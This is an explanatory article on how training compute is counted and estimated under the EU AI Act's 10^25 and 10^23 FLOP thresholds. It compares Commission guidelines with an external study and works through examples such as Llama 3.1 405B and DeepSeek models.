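# Counting training compute under the EU AI Act, including for training spread over many sites

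## What the compute threshold is and what crossing it triggers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns finished AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but Chapter V covers the large models on which many such systems run, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models. Its duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of the most advanced models have additional duties because the Act treats those models as a source of "systemic risk".

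The EU AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify the most advanced models early. It presumes that a model is among them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider can contest this presumption before the European Commission, which enforces Chapter V through its AI Office, but the additional duties for these models apply while the Commission decides.

### Training, and the unit of the count

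A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters. Training means finding good values for them, using data that software has first split into small units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word.

Training repeats one cycle many times. In the forward pass, the model takes in some tokens and computes a prediction, usually of the next token. In the backward pass, the training software works back through the network from the error in that prediction, computing which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error. It then makes those changes and moves on to the next batch of data. A finished model runs only forward passes when it answers a user's question.

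Almost all of this is arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations, and the AI Act's threshold applies only to that total. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The total and the speed are easy to confuse because "FLOPS" and "FLOPs" are both used as abbreviations. The number of FLOP a data centre performs depends on how long it runs as well as on its speed.

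The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an approximation for the training compute of an ordinary large language model, which is about six operations per parameter per training token. By this approximation, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes almost exactly 10^25 FLOP.

In a worked example, the Commission gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres, as 989 trillion FLOP/s and assumes that training achieves half of that. At this rate, reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, which is about 640 years on a single H100 or a little over three weeks on 10,000 of them. The model in the Commission's example, a language model with one billion parameters, took 370,000 chip-hours and about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth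 of the threshold.

### Two routes to "systemic risk"

The classification depends on definitions in Article 3 of the Act. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread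 at scale along the value chain. Article 3(66) defines general-purpose AI systems, which are products built on general-purpose AI models. The compute threshold does not apply to these systems. Article 3(67) defines the floating-point operation.

High-impact capabilities are a relative standard, which the Commission expects to move as models improve. A model that was among the most advanced at its release may therefore fall behind later, even if it hasn't changed.

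Article 51(1), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* reproduces in full, has two routes by which a general-purpose AI model becomes a model with systemic risk:

- **Capability.** The model has high-impact capabilities, which an assessor is to evaluate with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks.
- **Designation.** The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts, and it must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII.

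The Annex XIII criteria for designating a model include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and the numbers of business users and end-users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The Commission can therefore designate a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP if its reach or test results justify that.

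Under Article 51(2), which belongs to the capability route, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative amount of computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The legal condition is capability, and compute is the evidence used to infer it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this whole route the "compute threshold condition", a handy shorthand that combines the condition with the evidence for it.

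Training compute can be a misleading guide to capability, because a total in FLOP measures only how much arithmetic went into a model. A developer could use 10^25 FLOP on poor data or a bad design and end up with a mediocre model. Article 52(2) therefore lets a provider argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The most natural argument is that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The Commission wants to see achieved or forecast benchmark results to support this, and strongly advises providers to add any other information that bears on capability, such as architecture, parameter count, data curation and expected tool use.

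This test is demanding because the provider carries the burden of proof and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also weigh how far the total exceeds 10^25, so the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a stronger case than the provider of one trained with 10^26. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have removed the risk, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks and that the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties. If the Commission accepts a provider's case, the additional duties end when it informs the provider. It can reopen the question if the facts change or the provider's information turns out to have been misleading.

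A model trained on less than 10^25 FLOP can still come under the additional duties. Article 51 does not presume that smaller models lack high-impact capabilities, and designation exists partly to cover smaller models that have them. In practice, though, little obliges the provider of a smaller model to notify the Commission. The Commission can set benchmarks that would also trigger notification, but until it does, the only triggers are the 10^25 FLOP threshold and a separate compute threshold for actors who heavily modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A very capable model trained on 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore come under the additional duties mainly if the Commission or the scientific panel noticed it.

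### The lower line at 10^23 FLOP

The threshold matters only if the model is a general-purpose AI model. Article 3(63) sets no number for that, but the Commission's guidelines give an indicative criterion, which is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

The figure comes from recital 98 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. The recital says that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, which means learning to predict parts of the data from other parts without human labels. The Commission converted this into compute by looking at eight models of roughly that size, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Training them took between 7.5 × 10^22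 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP each. The Commission had proposed a different value in its public consultation. It changed that value because several of its earlier reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it decided that these models were not representative of those the Act should cover.

The second part of the criterion covers models that generate language because they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission holds that no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities. It also includes image and video generators because they can produce a wide range of visual content on request, although it concedes that they are typically narrower.

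In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources is clearly in scope. It meets both parts of the criterion because it generates text and exceeds 10^23 FLOP, and the breadth of its data suggests general ability. A speech-transcription model trained with the same compute also meets both parts, but it is out of scope if transcription is all it can do competently, because it then fails the Act's definition, which prevails over the criterion. Conversely, an unusually capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be in scope if it satisfies the definition.

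The 10^25 figure is in the legislation and has a defined legal effect, while the 10^23 figure is the Commission's rule of thumb for applying a definition that does not mention compute. The two totals also cover different computation, since the count towards 10^25 includes more than the training steps themselves.

### What the provider must do on each side

| Training compute | Starting assumption | Main duties under Chapter V |
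| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose AI model | None |
| Above 10^23 and up to 10^25 FLOP, with a qualifying modality | General-purpose AI model | Technical documentation, information for downstream developers, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus notification, model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |

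Article 53 contains the basic duties. The provider must draw up technical documentation covering the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and keep it ready for the AI Office. It must give developers who want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining. It must publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union.

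Many open-source providers are exempt from some of these obligations. If the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights (the trained parameter values) are public along with information on architecture and usage, the provider need not prepare technical documentation, give information to downstream developers or appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, since published weights reveal little about the data used to train them. The Commission reads the licence condition strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of monthly users. Charging for access also rules out the exemption.

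The open-weight exemption from the documentation duties ends above 10^25 FLOP. An open-weight developer whose next model exceeds the threshold takes on the documentation and systemic-risk duties together. Crossing it therefore adds more new duties for that developer than for a closed-weight developer that was already writing the documentation.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level from developing, selling or using the model. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission treats these duties as continuing across the model's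 whole lifecycle, which it considers to begin when the large pre-training run starts. A provider that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP therefore has to start this work before release.

### Why the legislators chose compute

Timing is probably the strongest reason for using a compute threshold. Developers have to plan the training of a large model and reserve chips in advance. According to Recital 112 of the Act, providers can therefore know before training ends whether they will meet the threshold. Capability tests give firm results only once there is a model to test, which is too late for the regulator to talk to the developer during training.

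Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, and a limit on either alone would be a poor guide. For example, one of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, while another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The smaller model took about 1.7 times as much compute (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP against 7.5 × 10^22), but counting parameters alone would rank it lower.

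Training cost closely follows compute, because developers buy or rent chip time by the hour. At an assumed price of two dollars per H100-hour, the 5.6 million chip-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP would cost about 11 million dollars, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. Organisations without that budget can usually tell they are below the threshold without careful counting, so the burden of the rule falls mostly on firms that can bear it.

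The threshold relies on a correlation between training compute and capability. Recital 111 treats cumulative training compute as a relevant metric for identifying high-impact capabilities, and language models have tended to improve fairly predictably as developers put more compute into them. The correlation is loose, however, because better data and better algorithms give more capability for the same number of operations. The Commission itself describes training compute as an imperfect proxy, and Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds, through delegated acts, when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary.

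### Legal footing and dates

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that adopts a different reading does so at its own risk and may have to defend it in court. The guidelines' status matters for the count because Article 51(2) refers only to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", and nearly all the detail on what that means comes from the guidelines. The Commission can also revise or withdraw them. Several internal cross-references in the July 2025 text, C(2025) 5045 final, point up to three paragraphs too early, so paragraph numbers are worth checking before citing them.

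The Act's first substantial amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the compute threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists one amendment to Chapter V, to Article 56(6) on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Omnibus also restated the Commission's power to change that figure by delegated act, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the Council.

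Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, except for Article 101 on fines (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). For the first year, the duties were legally binding and the Commission could decide on classification, but it could not punish a breach. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

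## Deciding which computation counts

The presumption in Article 51(2) depends on how much computation was used to train a model, but the article doesn't define which computation counts. Besides the final training run, the developer may have used older models to write training data, trained a separate model to grade answers, and run hundreds of smaller experiments. Depending on which of these count, the same model's total can be just under 10^25 FLOP or several times that.

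### The general rule

The Act's only guidance on which computation counts is in recital 111. The total includes computation for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*). The recital's three examples are pre-training (the large first run on broad data), fine-tuning (later and usually smaller training towards particular tasks or behaviour) and synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training data).

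The annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It gives only examples of what to include and leave out, because the Commission considers a complete list infeasible given how widely training methods vary and how quickly they change. Providers have to apply the general rule to everything else.

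The recital refers to the developer's intention, whereas the general rule refers to the effect on the model. A developer could claim, for example, that safety training doesn't count because it was never meant to enhance capabilities. Under the guidelines, however, any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts, whatever its purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also advises against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to tell apart from capability training and can itself make a model more capable.

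The general rule applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 criterion, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP of parameter updates and 3 × 10^22 FLOP of data generation therefore stays below 10^23, even though the total is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

### What the Commission includes

Parameter updates are usually the largest item. They include the forward and backward passes of pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The stages after pre-training, known as post-training, used to be almost negligible. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute. But they cite an estimate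 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, used about 20% of its compute budget on post-training. A provider that stops counting at the end of pre-training could therefore miss a substantial share.

The Commission also counts the forward passes that generate synthetic data, including data the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because finding the best 10 required generating the rest. Keeping one sample in 100 therefore takes ten times as much generation compute per kept sample as keeping one in ten.

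The last item covers weights that a developer reuses. Developers sometimes merge several models by averaging their parameters, or start a new model from the parameters of an existing one instead of from random values. In both cases, the compute that trained the reused weights counts towards the new model. A developer that takes its own earlier model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it for another 5 × 10^24 has a total of 1.1 × 10^25. (Different rules apply to a company that modifies someone else's model.)

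The guidelines do not explain how to avoid double counting when merged models share some of their training. Erben and colleagues suggest counting the shared part once and then adding the part unique to each model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, makes four specialised copies with another 10^24 each, and averages them. The total by this method is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas adding up the full training of all four copies would give 3.2 × 10^25. Averaging several saved copies from a single run adds almost nothing to the total, because each copy includes the training of the ones before it.

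The study is less strict about mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. If a developer builds one out of ten existing models, the study would count only the compute of the largest, on the grounds that the combination mostly reuses abilities its parts already have. It acknowledges that developers could use this to hide compute. The Commission's wording on reused weights suggests adding up the compute of all ten instead. For ten models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, the sum is 2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, while the largest is 2 × 10^24, which is below it.

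### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission excludes compute for purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. If the developer later trains the model on transcripts of those attacks, the same forward passes have produced private training data, so the work is not purely diagnostic and the exclusion no longer applies.

It also excludes compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This covers exploratory research that leads to better training techniques, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. The exclusion makes sense because every model's total would otherwise include a share of the compute from all its developer's past research. But it fits poorly with the rule on discarded samples, since the compute for a large batch of generated data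 counts in full if the developer uses 1% of the data, but not at all if the developer uses none.

As worded, the exclusion also depends on people reading the results. If an AI agent runs the experiments and changes the training code itself, the findings affect the model without any human learning them, and the exclusion does not literally apply. The Commission will probably have to clarify this as developers automate more of their research.

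Two more exclusions cover the training of other models. The first is for parent models in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing model's outputs. The second is for auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going. Both exclusions mention only training, so they don't settle whether the compute used to run these models counts.

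The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which take up a lot of memory. Training software can delete them and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass adds about a third to the arithmetic but doesn't change the trained model, so the Commission leaves this recomputation out of the count.

Finally, the Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data on the grounds that it may be indistinguishable from other public data.

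Data filtering appears on neither list. Erben and colleagues would exclude data preprocessing, but filtering seems to count under the general rule, because it improves the model through its data and not through what people learn from it. The amount of compute depends on the size of the filter. A classifier with one billion parameters would use about 10^23 FLOP to read 50 trillion tokens, or 1% of the threshold, while a language model with 70 billion parameters would use 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 70%.

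### Changes from the April 2025 draft

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025, proposed a narrower rule, counting only activities that were part of training or fed directly into it. The rule excluded everything before the large pre-training run, including research, prototyping, small test runs and the tuning of training settings. It also excluded techniques that improve a model only while it is in use, such as software that lets it call tools.

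Under the final text, a developer can no longer exclude computation just because it took place before the main run. Whether it counts now depends on how it contributed to the model. Most early experiments are still exempt, because they contribute only through what researchers learn from them.

The draft counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, whether or not the data was public. It expressly allowed reasonable estimates where a provider had used another company's model or bought a finished dataset, and so might not know how much compute went into the data or how many samples the producer had rejected. The final version adds the rule on discarded samples and the exclusion for public data but drops that specific permission. Providers now have to rely on the general 30% error margin, which replaced the draft's presumption that approximations were valid if they changed the result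 by less than 5%.

The draft also named mixture-of-experts models as an example of combining smaller models. The final text replaces this example with merging and averaging. The original example could confuse readers because developers usually train all the experts together in one run, so there is no separate training compute to add up. The final text also adds exclusions for distillation parents, auxiliary models and recomputation.

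Another change affects providers that keep training a model after release. In the draft, a provider's own modifications could create a distinct model if they used more than about a third of the relevant compute threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the final guidelines treat all later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. This suggests that compute used before and after release counts toward a single total. However, Recital 111 refers only to methods used before deployment, so a provider could argue that training after release does not count toward that total.

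### The test proposed by the Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues propose a test for techniques that aren't on any list. A provider would count computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. They call this "inclusion by default", but the test is narrower than the name suggests because it excludes computation used to generate synthetic data that another developer could reuse.

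The second question is meant for systems like AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, running its neural network many times. The study estimates that this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the resulting position took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99.8% of the computation. The search qualifies under the second question because the positions came from the network's current way of playing and would be much less useful for training a different model. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but language models increasingly learn from their own attempts in a similar way. The Commission's rules also count the search, because they treat the games as private synthetic data.

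The study's other case is preference tuning of Tülu 405B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers collected answers to a set of prompts from Tülu 405B itself and from a pool of other models. Another capable model, such as GPT-4o, graded the answers, and the developers paired better answers with worse ones. Training then made Tülu 405B more likely to give the better answer in each pair, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference.

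Under the study's test, the training passes count, and so do the frozen copy's forward passes, because its outputs are useless for training another model. The answers and grades don't count, because other developers could reuse them. The training passes take the usual six operations per parameter per token, and the frozen copy's forward passes take another two. For 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, the total is roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model. The Commission's rules would also count generating the answers if the developers kept them private, and probably grading them too.

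Those extra items would hardly change the compute total for Tülu. But this tiny amount of compute raised the model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2, and according to the study, techniques that use so little compute can improve the specific capabilities that matter for systemic risk. A better counting rule can't fix this problem, because these techniques add so little to the total.

The study would let providers leave out operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about a particular technique. This would save providers from tracking hundreds of small items. The 20% figure comes from comparing two common ways of estimating compute, which differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the two reduces the discrepancy to a factor of about 1.18, or 18%, which the study rounds up to 20%.

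This exemption would let a provider report just under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when its full total was almost 1.25 × 10^25. The guidelines contain no such exemption. Their 30% margin is for uncertainty in the estimate, not for items a provider knowingly omits.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

In distillation, a teacher model's outputs guide the training of a student model. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which can easily exceed the compute used to train the student. If the teacher generates text to train the student, its forward passes fall under the rule on synthetic data and count unless the text is public. Often, though, the teacher processes existing text and supplies soft labels, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The guidelines don't mention soft labels, but these clearly contribute to the student's capabilities,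 so the general rule should include the compute used to produce them.

Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although their second question doesn't quite support it. A frozen teacher gives the same labels for a fixed text regardless of the student's state. The teacher's outputs depend on the student only when it grades the student's own writing. The study lists distillation as a technique to include without making this distinction, and elsewhere calls it an open problem.

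The exclusion for the teacher's training probably depends on how the student starts. If the student's parameters start as random values, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count. But a developer can also make a small model by removing parts of a large one and continuing to train the rest. The small model then inherits weights, so the compute that trained them counts under the rule on reused weights. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore have totals that differ by the compute of an entire pre-training run.

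*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled or quantised version is general-purpose. This reading fits quantisation, which stores the same weights with less precision. It is hard to reconcile with the annex for a distilled model that starts from random parameter values, because the original model's training never updated the distilled model's parameters.

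In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at each task, called rollouts, and the developer then trains it on some or all of them. The guidelines don't mention rollouts by name, but private rollouts are synthetic data, so the forward passes that produce them count, including those for discarded attempts. Applying the study's second question leads to the same answer, because the attempts come from the current model.

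Leaving out rollouts can greatly reduce the compute counted for this stage. Suppose a model generates 16 rollouts for each problem and trains on two of them. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so if the rollouts are equally long, generating them accounts for nearly three quarters of the stage's compute.

Scoring the rollouts may require a reward model. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model, but the forward passes that score rollouts help determine the parameter updates and should count under the general rule. The auxiliary-model exclusion is harder to apply when the value function shares parameters with the main model, because the same backward pass then trains both. The Commission applies the exclusion "whether or not" the two models are the same, but it also requires providers to include any compute that directly updates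 the main model. The safer reading is that the shared passes count.

### How publishing data changes the total

The exclusion for public synthetic data makes most sense for data that a developer finds online. Much of the text on the web now comes from language models, and nobody who collects it can tell how much compute went into it. But read literally, the exclusion also covers data that a provider generates itself and then publishes. If it applied to AlphaGo Zero, publishing its self-play games would remove more than 99.8% of its compute total without changing the program.

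Relying on this reading is risky. The Commission's reason for the exclusion doesn't apply to a provider that knows exactly how much compute it used, and publishing the data doesn't change how much it contributed to the model's capabilities. The text also doesn't specify whether the data must be public before training, or whether publishing only the selected samples is enough to exclude the discarded ones. Commercial interest limits the problem somewhat, because a developer that publishes its best training data gives it to its competitors.

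Erben and colleagues would avoid the problem by excluding all reusable synthetic data, public or not. They compare it to a dataset written by people, which a developer can store and use for many models. They also note that the compute can be hard to trace. UltraFeedback, a preference-tuning dataset, contains answers from 17 models, and the developers of many of them have not disclosed how much compute they used. These are good practical arguments, but recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the compute to be counted, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Their rule would also let a developer move a growing share of its compute out of the total by generating more and better data before training starts.

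### An inventory for a model near the threshold

An example shows the effect of these choices. A developer trains a language model with 100 billion parameters, starting from random values, on 13.5 trillion tokens. Some of these tokens come from an older model, and a larger teacher model supplies soft labels for others. The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning. The amounts are invented, and the figures below assume six operations per parameter per token for training and two for a forward pass.

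| Item | Assumption | 10^24 FLOP | Counts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 13.5 trillion tokens | 8.10 | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20 billion tokens | 0.01 | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | Older 200-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens; developer keeps a quarter | 0.80 | Yes |
| Teacher's soft labels | 400-billion-parameter teacher reads 600 billion tokens | 0.48 | Yes, under the general rule |
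| Rollouts | Model writes 3 trillion tokens | 0.60 | Yes |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | Model trains on 500 billion of those tokens | 0.30 | Yes |
| Scoring of rollouts | 20-billion-parameter reward model reads all 3 trillion tokens | 0.12 | Yes, under the general rule |
| **Total that counts** | | **10.41** | |
| Training of the teacher | 15 trillion tokens | 36.00 | No |
| Training of the reward model | 2.5 trillion tokens | 0.30 | No |
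| Evaluations and red-teaming | 500 billion tokens | 0.10 | No |
| Failed experiments | Various small runs | 1.50 | No |
| Recomputation of activations | One extra forward pass throughout pre-training | 2.70 | No |

The table leaves out the training of the older model that generated the synthetic data. The guidelines mention only the forward passes that generate such data, and the exclusion for distillation parents probably covers the older model's training.

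The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. If only pre-training counted, the total would be almost 20% below the threshold. The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time.

| Choice | Total in 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only parameter updates | 8.41 | No |
| Publish the synthetic data and exclude all of its generation | 9.61 | No |
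| Publish the selected samples but still count the discarded ones | 10.21 | Yes |
| Leave out the rollouts | 9.81 | No |
| Leave out the teacher's soft labels | 9.93 | No |
| Leave out the scoring of rollouts | 10.29 | Yes |
| Start from the teacher's weights instead of random values | 46.41 | Yes |
| Apply the study's test | 9.61 | No |
| Apply the study's test and its 20% allowance | 8.10 | No |

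The guidelines clearly require the provider to count private synthetic data, and leaving out the rollouts would be hard to defend for the same reason. It is less clear whether the soft labels count, because only the general rule covers them, and that choice is enough to decide the outcome here. It is also unclear whether publishing the selected samples removes the discarded ones from the count. The Commission expects providers to document the assumptions behind their estimates, and a provider this close to 10^25 would do well to record these two decisions and its reasons for them.

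## Estimating the total from the model or from the hardware

Once a provider knows which computation counts, it needs a figure in FLOP for each item. Developers usually calculate this figure either from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the chips they used and how long the chips ran. The European Commission calls these the architecture-based and hardware-based approaches. Providers can choose either approach for each item, or use any other method that is accurate enough.

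### Six operations per parameter per token

For an ordinary large language model, the architecture-based approach comes down to one formula:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The six is the number of operations per parameter per token in training. Two of them occur in the forward pass, where the chip multiplies each parameter by one number from its layer's input and adds the product to a running sum.

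The backward pass involves two calculations of the same size in every layer. One finds how the error depends on each parameter, which the software needs to update that parameter. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the software needs to continue to the previous layer. Each takes two operations per parameter per token, so the backward pass takes four and the full cycle, including the forward pass, takes six.

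The formula leaves out very little arithmetic. Erben and colleagues consider normalisation and other operations on single numbers insignificant next to the matrix multiplications. Updating the parameters also takes some computation, but only once per batch, and batches are large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that they grew to 94.4 million tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

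D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. One of the Commission's reference models was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Entering 61 billion would make the estimate too low by a factor of 164.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Meta could have calculated this before training began, using only the planned sizes of the model and dataset.

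### Long training texts

Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to earlier ones. Attention multiplies intermediate results with each other, so 6 · P · D doesn't include these operations. Their number grows with the length of the training sequences.

For a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, the missing share depends on the sequence length in tokens, n, and the model's width, d, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. A typical layer has about 12d² parameters, so its forward pass takes about 24d² operations per token. Attending to half the sequence, the average over all positions, adds about 2nd. The ratio of these added operations to the first 24d² is n/(12d), and it stays the same in the backward pass because both parts double.

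Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. Most of its training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, for which attention adds 4%, and about 5% used sequences of 131,000 tokens, for which attention adds 67%. The weighted average is a little over 7%, which gives a total of about 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, so the simple formula was about 6% too low. They recommend the simple formula for most purposes, and a more detailed calculation if training mainly uses sequences longer than 100,000 tokens.

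The Commission's test for when the omission is negligible seems to contain a mistake. Its guidelines limit the formula to "large" models, whose number of parameters must be significantly larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Every language model passes this test. Even for a context of a million tokens, a twelfth is only about 83,000, and the smallest of the Commission's own reference models has 600 million parameters. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al.), which the Commission cites, compares the context with the model's width instead. Under that version of the test, Llama's longest sequences are a problem, because the model's width of 16,384 is not much larger than a twelfth of 131,000 tokens, or about 10,900.

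### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its subnetworks, or experts, for each token. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts, of which six process any given token, plus one that processes every token. As a result, only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active for each token. The rest add no computation, so P has to be the number of active parameters.

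The Commission defines P as the *total* number of parameters, which works only because it gives the formula for "some dense" models. It gives no version for mixture-of-experts models, where using the total would be wrong. For those models, its more general formula, the number of passes multiplied by the operations in each pass, implies using active parameters, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

| Model | Active parameters | All parameters | Training tokens | FLOP from active parameters | FLOP from all parameters |
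| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

For all three DeepSeek models, using the wrong parameter count moves the estimate across the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used about a third of that amount, but the mistaken calculation gives six times the threshold.

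DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a harder case because the correct calculation gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, only 3% below the threshold. Training the model on another trillion tokens, or having it generate three trillion, would use the remaining 3 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's post-training includes reinforcement learning for separate specialist models, which are then distilled into the final model. Whatever part of that compute counts has to be added to the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

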